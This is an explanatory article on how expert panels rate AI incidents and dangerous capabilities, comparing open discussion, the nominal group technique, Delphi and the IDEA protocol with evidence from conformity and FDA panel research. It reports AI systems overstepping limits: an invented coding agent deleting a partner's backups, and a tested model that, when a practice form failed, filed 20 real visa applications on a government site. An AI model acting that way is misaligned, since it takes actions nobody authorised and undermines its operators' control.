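# Group formats for panels that rate AI incidents and dangerous capabilities: open discussion, nominal group technique, Delphi and the IDEA protocol

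## What does an AI severity or hazard panel have to judge?

An AI severity or hazard panel is a small group of experts who judge how bad an event involving an AI system was, how likely a known danger is to cause harm, or what a worrying test result means. AI companies, government institutes and regulators can use these judgements to decide whether a problem goes to senior management, whether a company has to tell the authorities, or whether a model goes on sale. The panellists can rarely look up the right answer, so they have to weigh incomplete evidence and then combine their opinions into one result.

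The group's format can change that result. Four formats come from outside AI. In an open discussion, people talk in no fixed order until they agree on a rating. The nominal group technique is a meeting with silent writing, turn-taking and a private vote. Delphi uses repeated anonymous questionnaires, with a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In the IDEA protocol, each member makes a private estimate before and after a discussion, and the facilitator averages the later estimates. The right format for an AI panel depends partly on what the panel has to judge, and people in the field use different terms for that.

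### Incidents and hazards

A common starting point is a pair of definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury (including psychological injury), disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property (including financial loss), communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or condition, including a near miss, that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

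One event can involve both an incident and a hazard. In an invented case, used here as a running example, a company is testing a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software without step-by-step instructions. During the test the agent deletes a partner company's backups, and the partner's service is down for six hours. Under the OECD definitions this is an incident, since the partner lost data and working time. The fault that made the agent delete the backups is also a hazard if it could plausibly do the same thing elsewhere. A panel could rate the six-hour outage or what the fault might do next, and the two ratings may differ widely.

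Some definitions of an AI incident are broader than the OECD's. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases drawn mostly from press reports, include events that nearly caused harm, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues.

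US federal guidance from October 2026 uses another test, the "control incident". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes this as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. Hoefer's example is a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. This looks like a control incident, but under the OECD wording it is probably a hazard, or at most a very slight incident.

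Panellists also need to know where one incident stops and the next begins. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, counts a harmful event or continuous episode as a single incident, and includes later investigations, lawsuits and recalls in it. The choice can affect severity ratings when the same fault occurs in many places. If ten panels each rate one small deletion, they may all call it minor, although Perset and Aranda allow for smaller incidents adding up to a serious one.

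### Severity on five levels

Severity is how bad the harm is or could be. Perset and Aranda define a "serious" AI incident, with examples such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but they leave it to each jurisdiction to assess seriousness. A panel therefore needs its own scale. From here on, a severity rating means a place on an ordered scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

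The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that classifies cases from the AI Incident Database, has five levels with the same end points. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* applies them to 13 types of harm. For a separate survey of experts, MIT FutureTech, a research group at the institute, wrote out criteria for ten types of harm, many of them in numbers. Three of the ten look like this:

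| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or brief and local disruption |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to significant local disruption |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Regional disruption, up to failure of a critical service |
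| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Regional to national collapse |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Continental to global collapse |

Numbers help, but these bands are wide. One panellist who chooses level 4 may have a few hundred deaths in mind, and another may have a million. A loss of $50 billion has no level, because level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion.

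A panel also needs a rule for rating events that cause several types of harm. MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level that applied. This is simple, but it gives a privacy breach affecting up to a million people the same rating (level 3) as dozens of casualties. The scale draws on *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which expressly does not claim that a level means the same thing across types of harm.

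Finally, the instructions have to specify which harm the number describes. The Incident Tracker's ratings cover the harm described in incident reports. An older scale in the AI Incident Database also covers harm that "nearly occurred", so an event in which a few people almost died can get the same level as one in which a few people died. A panel could instead rate the worst plausible outcome. This suits hazards, but "plausible" has no agreed cut-off. One panellist may take it to mean a one-in-ten chance and another a one-in-ten-thousand chance, without either noticing the difference until someone asks.

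### A level, a number, or a yes or no

A severity level does not include likelihood, the chance that the harm happens within a stated period. Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of both an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. A panel that rates a hazard may therefore have to give a probability as well as a severity level.

In MIT FutureTech's survey, experts had 100 points to spread over five severity levels for each of 24 AI risks, according to how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. An expert could put 70 points on "minor" and 5 on "catastrophic". A single severity level cannot express that opinion, because it would leave out either the possibility of catastrophe or how unlikely the expert thinks it is.

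Other panels estimate a quantity, such as how many people a type of AI system has harmed. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) ask experts for a plausible range when no public data supports even a rough estimate. If the top of the range is more than a hundred times the bottom, or if the experts reach no consensus, the analyst records that the evidence supports no estimate, which Mengesha and colleagues regard as a valid finding. A panel that must return a whole number from 1 to 5 can't record this result unless the form includes an option for it.

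A yes-or-no question usually concerns a threshold. Many of these thresholds come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. The result often depends on uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of success at a harmful task compared with working without it. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into tiers on this basis. A model reaches the second tier for chemical and biological weapons if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A test can measure how often novices succeed, but someone still has to decide how much help is meaningful.

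OpenAI announced one such decision in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), saying that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It meant that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

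The wording of a threshold question can affect which safeguards a model gets. OpenAI writes in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A panellist who thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold will probably answer no to "Has it crossed the threshold?" and will also answer no to "Can you rule out that it has?" The first answer lets the model go ahead, while the second leads to stricter safeguards.

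### Agreement, accuracy and calibration

A panel's members can agree without being accurate, because agreement is only how close their ratings are to one another, while accuracy is how close the ratings are to the truth. For example, five panellists who misread the same log file in the same way will all give the same wrong rating.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Calibrated estimates can still be uninformative. If one in ten of the hazards on a list leads to harm within a year, a panellist who gives every hazard a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but those estimates don't help anyone decide which hazards to fix first.

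To measure a panel's accuracy or calibration, we need outcomes to compare with its judgments. If a panel gives a 15% chance that a fault will cause another incident by June, anyone can check in July whether it did. One forecast is little evidence of how well a panel judges, but a few hundred are good evidence. A rating of the worst plausible outcome usually has no date when it can be checked. If the panel gives a high rating and engineers then repair the fault, the worst does not happen, whether the rating was right or far too high. If the panel gives a low rating and nothing happens, the rating may have been right, or it may have been too low and luck prevented the harm.

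Even harm that has already happened can be hard to establish. Paeth and colleagues point out that blaming an AI system for a harm requires a claim about what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Logs may also be incomplete or permanently lost, so mandatory reporting would not remove the problem.

Much of the evidence about group formats comes from forecasting, where researchers can score answers against outcomes. That evidence applies fairly directly to an AI panel that estimates the probability of another incident. It applies less well to a panel that picks a severity level, because nobody can say with much confidence which level was correct.

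### How far raters disagree before they meet

The AI Incident Database's editors have spent years deciding what happened in AI incidents and how to record it. Paeth and colleagues, reviewing more than 750 of them, describe four ambiguities that kept coming back:

- **Time.** Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty component came into use, and the harm did not end with the accusations, as many children went into foster care.
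- **Multiplicity.** The same system can fail many people in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues ran into this when they counted cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it. Only 12 database entries matched for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful cases in them ran from 10,014 to 110,025, because some entries covered one person and others a whole population of users.
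- **Harm to society.** YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more election-fraud content to the people already most sceptical of the result. Whether this harmed any one viewer is hard to say, even if it was bad for public life.
- **Missing facts.** Outsiders rarely know how the system worked or how many people it affected, and developers do not always know either.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, repeatedly refined the definitions and examples it gave annotators for classifying AI incidents. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because annotators draw on their own cultural and personal experience.

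MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) measures the disagreement. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports of ten incidents, using the same written criteria and no outside information. Before discussing anything, each reviewer rated the severity of ten types of harm for each incident, which produced 100 pairs of ratings.

MIT measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

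κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement is weighted by the square of the distance between the ratings, so a 2 against a 3 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 4 counts as 9. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two reviewers reached 0.31 for severity, conventionally labelled "fair". They reached 0.56, or "moderate", for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, though on only ten pairs of ratings.

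A kappa of 0.31 measures how far the reviewers agreed beyond chance, not the share of ratings that matched. Most incidents cause only a few of the ten types of harm, so most ratings were probably "negligible", and chance alone would then produce many matches. Suppose two raters each give 90 ratings of 1 and ten ratings of 3, and match on 88 of the 100. Chance would produce 82 matches, so they have 12 mismatches where chance would give 18, and their kappa is 1 − 12/18, or 0.33. The reviewers' kappa therefore suggests that they often disagreed when at least one of them saw real harm. With only two people and ten incidents, 0.31 is a rough estimate. But these were informed people with identical instructions, and one of them could easily have triggered an escalation where the other would not.

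MIT attributes the disagreement to differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete reports and categories that require judgement. The wording of the criteria probably matters too. When Mylius spot-checked a language model's severity ratings against a human's, the two differed more often for harms with qualitative criteria than for harms with numerical ones.

MIT's two reviewers rated each item alone, then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus label. MIT used these labels as the benchmark for its language models. This is reasonable when there is no outcome to check the ratings against, but a high score means that a model agrees with two people who at first disagreed with each other. If one reviewer simply gave way on an item, its label reflects only the other's judgment.

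### Who rates now

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company, weighs the evidence on dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. This division of roles leaves open how the members arrive at a recommendation, including whether they write down a view before the meeting, who speaks first, and what happens to a minority opinion.

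The rules are also changing. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* as Astra neared a critical threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how OpenAI meets Californian and EU law, lists the evidence that goes into a threshold finding, including automated tests, expert attempts to make the model misbehave, and outside evaluations. The finding itself "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That wording is compatible with any of the four group formats, or with one person deciding alone.

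OpenAI has a separate internal response plan for incidents. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the plan contains procedures for deciding whether an event is a safety incident and how severe it is. The framework does not describe how staff arrive at the severity rating.

Such judgements are needed increasingly often. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues, and its guidelines cover the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. At each point, people have to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

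Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework, and both companies, like OpenAI, have to judge what their models' test results mean. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs dangerous-capability evaluations on models from several companies and has to make the same judgment as an outside evaluator.

Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires certain companies to report "serious incidents" to national authorities or to the EU's AI Office. In practice, the company's own staff must first recognise that an incident is serious, within whatever time the law allows, so regulators mostly get involved later. Hoefer describes voluntary US guidance under which developers would preserve evidence, reconstruct what an agent did and analyse the root cause. This would give a panel better material, but the panellists would still have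 to agree on what it shows.

### Five ratings of one incident

Suppose the company in the invented case convenes five panellists to consider the deleted backups. They must rate the severity of the worst plausible outcome from 1 to 5, and a panel rating of 3 or more triggers escalation to senior management. Before they meet, each panellist gives a private rating, made without seeing or hearing the others'.

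| Panellist | Private rating | Knows that the same fault exists in other deployments |
|---|---|---|
| A (the most senior) | 1 | No |
| B | 2 | No |
| C | 2 | No |
| D | 4 | Yes |
| E | 5 | Yes |

A, B and C have judged reasonably from what they know, which is that one company lost its backups and had its service back the same day. MIT FutureTech's criteria put a local disruption of that kind at level 1 or 2. D and E know that the fault exists elsewhere, so they are in effect rating a different event. Their worst plausible outcome includes many organisations losing their backups at once, perhaps some that run essential services.

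D and E have the same information but still differ by one level, probably because one reads "plausible" more broadly than the other. Sharing more facts may not close that gap. The other three differ from D and E because they lack a single fact, which D or E could tell them in one sentence but which they can't infer from the ratings of 4 and 5 alone.

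## What happens in open discussion, and do senior members dominate it?

Open discussion is much like an ordinary meeting. Nobody collects ratings beforehand, so in the deleted-backups case the panellists' five private opinions (1, 2, 2, 4 and 5) go unrecorded.

### The deleted backups in an open meeting

A, the most senior panellist, speaks first and says this looks like a 1, since a single partner was down for six hours and had its service back the same day. The other panellists have now heard a number, and people who hear a number before making their own estimate tend to end up closer to it than they otherwise would. Psychologists call this anchoring.

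B and C both had 2 in mind. They know of nothing that contradicts A, and one level hardly seems worth an argument, so B says "1 or 2" and C agrees. Part of this is conformity, which means moving one's opinion, or at least what one says, closer to the group's. But B and C may also be reasoning sensibly. If A has seen a lot of incidents, A's low rating is some evidence that this one is minor. However, C hears two low ratings and may count them as two independent pieces of evidence, although B's is partly based on A's. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on collective decisions, calls this an information cascade and gives the example of financial bubbles, in which traders buy because they assume that earlier buyers knew something.

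D had a 4 in mind but has now heard three low ratings, one from someone who may have a say in D's next promotion. D says it could perhaps be a 3 "if you look at it more broadly", and doesn't mention the other deployments. This is deference to rank, which, unlike conformity, needs only one senior person rather than a majority. E's 5 would now sound alarmist, so E says nothing, and the others take the silence for agreement.

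The talk goes on for another ten minutes, mostly about the outage, because all five members know about it. Every remark on how quickly the service came back gives A, B and C another reason for their existing view. The private ratings averaged 2.8, just under the middle of the scale, but the minutes record "level 2, agreed". This shift is an example of group polarisation, the tendency of a group to end up further in the direction it was already leaning. Escalation starts at 3, so senior management isn't told about the incident.

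A did nothing improper in this meeting. The median of the five private ratings was also 2, so a secret vote might have produced the same number. But the panel missed the fact about the other deployments. It also missed the split in the private ratings, a 4 and a 5 against three low ones, which could have led someone to ask for that fact.

In Solomon Asch's classic 1951 work on conformity, several people gave an obviously wrong answer on the experimenter's instructions, and Asch watched whether the one real participant would go along (described in Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023, *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*). No severity rating is obviously wrong in that way, which probably makes going along easier. Evidence on polarisation is more mixed. After five decades of conflicting results, *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions*, which covers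 33 articles, reports that groups tend overall to take more risk than individuals. On a severity panel, taking more risk would presumably mean escalating less, but worried safety specialists could just as well talk one another into higher ratings.

### Facts that only some members know

Many experiments have studied what happens to a fact that only some members of a group know, like D's and E's. In the first, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked 228 university students to choose between three invented candidates for student body president. The students read about the candidates alone, stated a preference, and then met in groups of four to agree on a choice.

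Each candidate had 16 attributes. The best candidate had eight good ones, four neutral and four bad, while the other two had only four good ones each. "Good" meant that other students had rated the attribute as desirable and important, so the choice could not be checked against an actual outcome. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read about all four of the best candidate's bad attributes but only two of the eight good ones, and different members got different good ones. The group could recover all eight if everyone mentioned their two. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can see which option is best only by pooling what they know.

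Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose the best candidate. Of the 38 groups whose information was split among members, 18% did, even though the experimenters had told everyone that other members might know things they did not.

Discussion made matters worse in some of these groups. Where the split favoured one particular weaker candidate, 61% of students preferred that candidate before the discussion and 75% afterwards. In the fully informed groups, support for the best candidate rose from 67% to 85%. Both results show polarisation, since discussion increased support for the leading candidate whether or not that candidate was the best.

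Stasser and Titus explain the result with two biases in what people bring up. People tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. A simple version of the second bias fits in one line. If each person who knows a fact has a chance *p* of mentioning it, independently of the others, and *n* people know it, then

chance that the fact comes up = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

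If *p* is 30%, a fact that all five panellists know has an 83% chance of coming up, and one that only D and E know has a 51% chance. If A's opening makes D and E more hesitant, so that their *p* drops to 10%, the chance that their fact comes up falls to 19%.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod later pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a more recent study of group decisions. Adding people doesn't seem to solve this problem. Larger groups talked for longer, but they devoted a greater share of their discussion to facts that everyone already had.

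Saying the fact aloud may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then a written record of a discussion in which every fact came out. People still hardly ever found the best candidate, because they judged the new facts in light of their first preference. In the backup case, A might hear about the other deployments and reply that those customers surely have better backups.

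These experiments were designed to be difficult. The participants had no expertise, and the best candidate's advantage consisted of many small points, none of them decisive. D and E have a single fact that could change everyone's mind, which is probably easier to get across. But AI incidents normally involve the same split of information. The engineer who read the logs, the person who talks to customers and the security specialist each know something different, which is usually why they are all on the panel.

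Seven groups with split information did choose the best candidate, and in all seven at least two members had favoured that candidate from the start. The backup panel has two such members, but in an open meeting they may not find out about each other.

### Does rank bring influence?

Some of the best records of real experts at work come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside specialists for advice on difficult drugs and medical devices and publishes the transcripts. Until August 2007, members voted aloud in turn, each giving reasons along with the vote. Since then they have voted simultaneously, usually by pressing a button, and explained their votes after the count.

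Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used this change to estimate how often members copied earlier voters. Their statistical model suggests that about half the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that panellists did so in about 9% of the one-by-one votes. Temporary members did this more than standing members. This is some evidence that status affects copying, since standing members are more established, but they may also copy less because they know the procedure better.

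Speaking early also helps a member's view prevail. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* (Broniatowski and Magee, 2013) studied meetings of one FDA device panel from 1997 to 2005 in which the vote was split, and found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority. Speaking order depended on where people sat, so this result is hard to attribute to later speakers having worse arguments. If a senior panellist usually speaks first, rank and speaking order reinforce each other.

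In one experiment, reviewers of biomedical grant proposals saw scores that supposedly came from other, anonymous reviewers, and could then change their own. Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'* reports that the most highly cited reviewers changed their scores 24% less often than the rest, and that women were 13.9% more likely than men to change theirs. Misha Teplitskiy, one of the researchers, said that taking other opinions into account is generally good, but the worry is that some groups do it more than others.

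When a meeting has to end in one number, a panellist who is reluctant to change their own rating can have the same effect on the result as one who persuades others to change theirs. Suppose a senior panellist goes from 1 to 2 and a junior one goes from 5 to 3. Their average falls from 3 to 2.5, although both listened and compromised.

*Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) found that experienced members and talkative members were more likely to vote against the majority, so the people who talk most don't always persuade the rest of the panel. Experience may make it easier to disagree in public, which would also fit the finding about temporary members. In an AI company, new hires and invited outsiders could find it hardest to dissent, and they may be the ones who have seen something the others haven't.

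Grant reviewers differ on how much discussion matters. In a survey, *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, 71% called discussion very or extremely effective in influencing the outcome. Some said that scores barely move, and one wrote that "the stronger reviewer will prevail". These are impressions, but *NIH peer review* reports that actual scores at the US National Institutes of Health vary considerably less after discussion than before, so reviewers do converge. This doesn't show whether they converge on the senior person's view or on the better one.

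There is fairly good evidence that people of higher status are harder to persuade. The evidence that they draw others towards their own views is more indirect, and much of it is about who speaks first. None of these panels included a member's line manager, and I expect rank to matter more in a company panel that does.

### Does rank bring accuracy?

Senior people's influence would be good if they were usually right. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Expert Status and Performance*, with 123 experts in medicine, epidemiology, ecology and related fields at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The experts briefly introduced themselves, then privately scored themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, whose answers the researchers knew.

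The experts agreed closely about who the best people were. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85 across the workshops, and the correlation was strong even where most participants were strangers who had heard each person speak for only about a minute. People with more years of experience generally received higher ratings.

Those ratings predicted accuracy poorly. In the six workshops, the correlation between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards. A negative correlation means that higher-status experts were more accurate. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

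This evidence is slightly weaker than it sounds, because a modest link could easily go undetected in workshops of 13 to 25 people. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to count as significant. Nine of the twelve correlations were negative, and their average, weighted by the number of participants, is about −0.18 both before and after discussion. Taken at face value, status would account for about 3% of the differences in accuracy. Status may therefore help a little, but not nearly enough to justify letting one person's view settle a rating.

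A later study of the Great Barrier Reef, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, similarly found that neither age nor academic title made a clear difference to the performance of its 76 participants. The 54 who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who had not.

This evidence all comes from life-science questions with known answers, so it applies better to estimating probabilities than to rating severity. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect seniority to be a better guide to severity, since people get even less feedback on their mistakes there.

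### What discussion is good for

The same workshops also provide some of the best evidence that discussion can help. Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six. Participants could ask what a word in a question meant, add context and challenge one another's evidence. In one workshop, several of the most experienced people improved substantially after hearing the others. However, a trained facilitator ran the discussions and everyone answered privately before and after, so the results don't show that an ordinary open meeting would help.

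For an AI panel, clarifying what the question means may be as useful as sharing facts. D and E could discover in two minutes of conversation that they read "plausible" differently, which they could not tell from their ratings alone.

Groups can also be good at recognising expertise. *Improving deliberation*, a chapter of online teaching notes on decision-making, describes an experiment by Sniezek in which small groups of undergraduates forecast a campus shop's sales. Some groups had to talk, pick their best member and submit that person's forecast. The chapter reports that they chose well, and the submitted forecasts had 7.5% less error than the simple average of the members' first estimates. But the chosen members had changed their forecasts after the discussion, always towards the group's average, which increased their error by 8.5%. The most knowledgeable members were too influenced by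 the group, which is the reverse of dominance. The students had past sales figures to argue from, though, while a severity panel has little evidence of who its best member is.

Discussion also adds an element of chance. In *Exploring the potential role of community engagement*, two grant panels discussed the same four proposals, starting from the same scores and written comments. They described the strengths and weaknesses differently and reached different scoring decisions each time. One panel included community members and the other only scientists, which may explain some of the difference, but either way a single panel's agreed rating is less certain than it looks.

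### Remedies aimed at rank

Hiding votes until everyone has voted is the practice with the most evidence from real panels. Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, compared 563 FDA committee meetings from before and after the FDA adopted it in 2007. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. Speaking time also became more even, members put more of their questions to one another, and discussions covered a wider range of topics.

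Chan and Markou suggest that members who can't wait to see how others vote have more reason to find out beforehand what the others think. In their analysis, the wider range of topics accounts for about half of the fall in unanimity, and the remaining effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that copying is an incomplete explanation. But the remaining effect is measured imprecisely, so their result doesn't rule out the copying that Newham and Midjord estimate.

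The recommendations seem to have improved too. Among drugs that the committees recommended before the change and the FDA approved without a boxed warning (its strongest safety warning), 14 of 43 later received one, compared with 6 of 68 recommended after the change. This fall held up when the researchers allowed for the newer drugs' shorter time on the market. Withdrawals for safety or efficacy reasons also fell, from 6 of 70 drugs to 5 of 145, but this fall was too small to be statistically clear. The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so they had not simply become more cautious.

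Every committee switched at the same time, so there was no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in those years. The result is still encouraging for AI panels, since hidden votes are easy to hold. But hidden votes won't remove the advantage of speaking first. Broniatowski and Magee found that later speakers were more often in the minority even at meetings with simultaneous votes.

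**Written ratings before the talk** go further, because they record each person's view before A speaks. The life-science workshops used them, but always with a facilitator, a display of everyone's estimates and a second private answer. The workshops' results support the combination but don't show how much the first written rating contributed.

Anonymity hides other people's rank, but panellists still know their own. In the grant experiment, reviewers didn't know whose scores they were seeing, yet the most cited reviewers still changed their own scores less than the rest. Anonymity may also fail in a panel of five colleagues, who may recognise one another from a turn of phrase or a fact that only the log engineer could know.

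**Letting juniors speak first** is sensible advice. The FDA findings on speaking order give it some indirect support but don't test it. A junior who goes first may try to guess what the senior person wants to hear. A random order would at least avoid making the same person go first each time.

**A chair who does not rate** would keep at least one powerful person's rating out of the discussion. The evidence for this is also indirect, because all the workshops had a facilitator and there were none without one for comparison. A chair who is everyone's boss can still steer the panel by choosing which questions to ask.

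Other remedies aim to bring out facts that the discussion would otherwise miss. *Improving deliberation* cites a 1995 experiment by Stasser and colleagues in which telling a group who its experts were helped bring out information that only those experts had. The evidence on appointing a devil's advocate is mixed, perhaps because people discount objections from someone whose job is to object. *Design and evaluation of a clinical competency committee*, written for the committees that assess trainee doctors, advises leaders to draw out what only one member knows and to avoid agreeing too soon. This is advice rather than a trial result, as is common in this area. Boudreau, in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review revised in January 2026, writes that even scientific peer review has had only "limited causal investigation".

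Chan and Markou advise committees to "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments". On the backup panel, the chair could ask each person what they know about the fault before anyone mentions a level. D could then bring up the other deployments without having to contradict A.

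## How does the nominal group technique work?

In the nominal group technique, panellists write down their thoughts alone, take turns reading them out, clear up misunderstandings, and then vote or rate in private. A chair who asks for facts before levels is already following part of this process.

Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven, two American management scholars, developed the technique at the University of Wisconsin in 1968 and published it in 1971. Stephenson (1978), in *An Empirical Test of the Nominal Group Technique*, traces it to their work on involving citizens in planning community programmes. They wanted everyone to contribute, including people who say little in ordinary meetings. The group is "nominal", meaning "in name only", while members write and vote, because they do so individually, though in the same room. Between those steps, they work together as a real group.

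### The steps

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The panel's task | One specific question, often sent in advance |
| Silent writing (5 to 20 minutes) | The question | A private list from each panellist |
| Turn-taking (up to 30 minutes) | The private lists | One shared list |
| Clarification (up to 30 minutes) | The shared list | The same list, with duplicates merged and unclear items explained |
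| Private vote (up to 10 minutes) | The clarified list | A ballot from each panellist |
| Tally | The ballots | A total for each item |
| Second vote (optional) | The totals and a discussion of them | Final totals |

The ideal group size is 5 to 10 people, according to NIATx's *Nominal Group Technique Instructions* (2025), a guide from the University of Wisconsin. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) lists studies with groups of 2 to 14 but cites a recommended maximum of 7.

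During turn-taking, each panellist reads out one item, and the facilitator writes it where everyone can see it. Nobody comments yet. The turns continue until nobody has anything left, and people can add items that occur to them along the way. Taking turns protects quiet members from being overlooked, since they may know more than the others realise. Stephenson describes an experiment with 12 graduate students in which two of the six quietest members were strong students, and the group used none of their ideas.

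Panellists use clarification to find out what an item means. They don't have to settle disagreements about it because, as McMillan and colleagues point out, anyone who dislikes an item can choose not to vote for it. In a version of the rules on Participedia, an online collection of methods for public participation, the group can change an item's wording only if its proposer agrees, and can delete an item only unanimously, so a senior panellist can't get an awkward item removed by calling it irrelevant.

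In the usual vote, each panellist picks the five most important items and scores them from 5 points for the most important down to 1. Some facilitators then show the totals, let the group discuss them and hold a second vote. A University of Kansas handout recommends this because it encourages minority opinions and reveals misunderstandings.

### Listing hazards and rating one incident

Delbecq and Van de Ven designed the technique for producing and ranking ideas. The closest task for an AI panel is hazard identification, or listing what could go wrong. Before releasing a coding agent, for example, a company could ask a panel, "How could this agent damage a customer's systems?" The panel would list hazards and rank them by how important it considers them.

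These lists can be long and hard to compare. Bitsch, Ferris and Lee (2009), in *Extension Teams Collecting Industry-Specific Stakeholder Input*, used a modified version of the technique to find out what worried Michigan's dairy industry. Seven sessions of about ten people produced an average of 103 items each, which the participants then privately rated as of high, medium, low or no importance. The researchers couldn't average the ratings across sessions because some groups had described broad issues and others narrow ones. Two panels listing hazards for the same AI model would probably have the same problem.

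A panel can also use the technique to rate a given item, such as the severity of one incident. Each panellist then writes down a rating and the reasons for it instead of a list of ideas. Boje and Murnighan (1978), in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, had students do this with numerical questions such as the diameter of Jupiter. The students wrote an estimate and one supporting fact or reason, presented their estimates in turn, discussed them briefly, and then made new estimates privately.

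A medical panel is a closer example of how a group could decide a yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. In *Development of a core outcome set for clinical trials*, a study of how to measure whether older people take their medicines properly, the panellists started from a fixed list of possible measures. They wrote their thoughts alone, and the organisers showed everyone's notes on screen without names. Each person then spoke about each item, the group discussed it, and everyone voted yes or no anonymously, with space to justify a no.

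### The deleted backups, taken in turn

Suppose the backup panel uses the technique to rate its incident. The facilitator asks, "How severe is the worst plausible outcome of this fault, and what do you know that bears on it?" The second half is important because if D gave only a rating of 4, the others would not learn about the other deployments.

The panellists write for ten minutes. Their private ratings are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, as before, and the facilitator collects them without reading them out. Then each panellist reads out one fact. A says the service came back the same day. B says only one partner lost data, and C says those backups are gone for good. D says the same fault exists in other deployments. Nobody has mentioned a level yet, so D doesn't have to contradict A.

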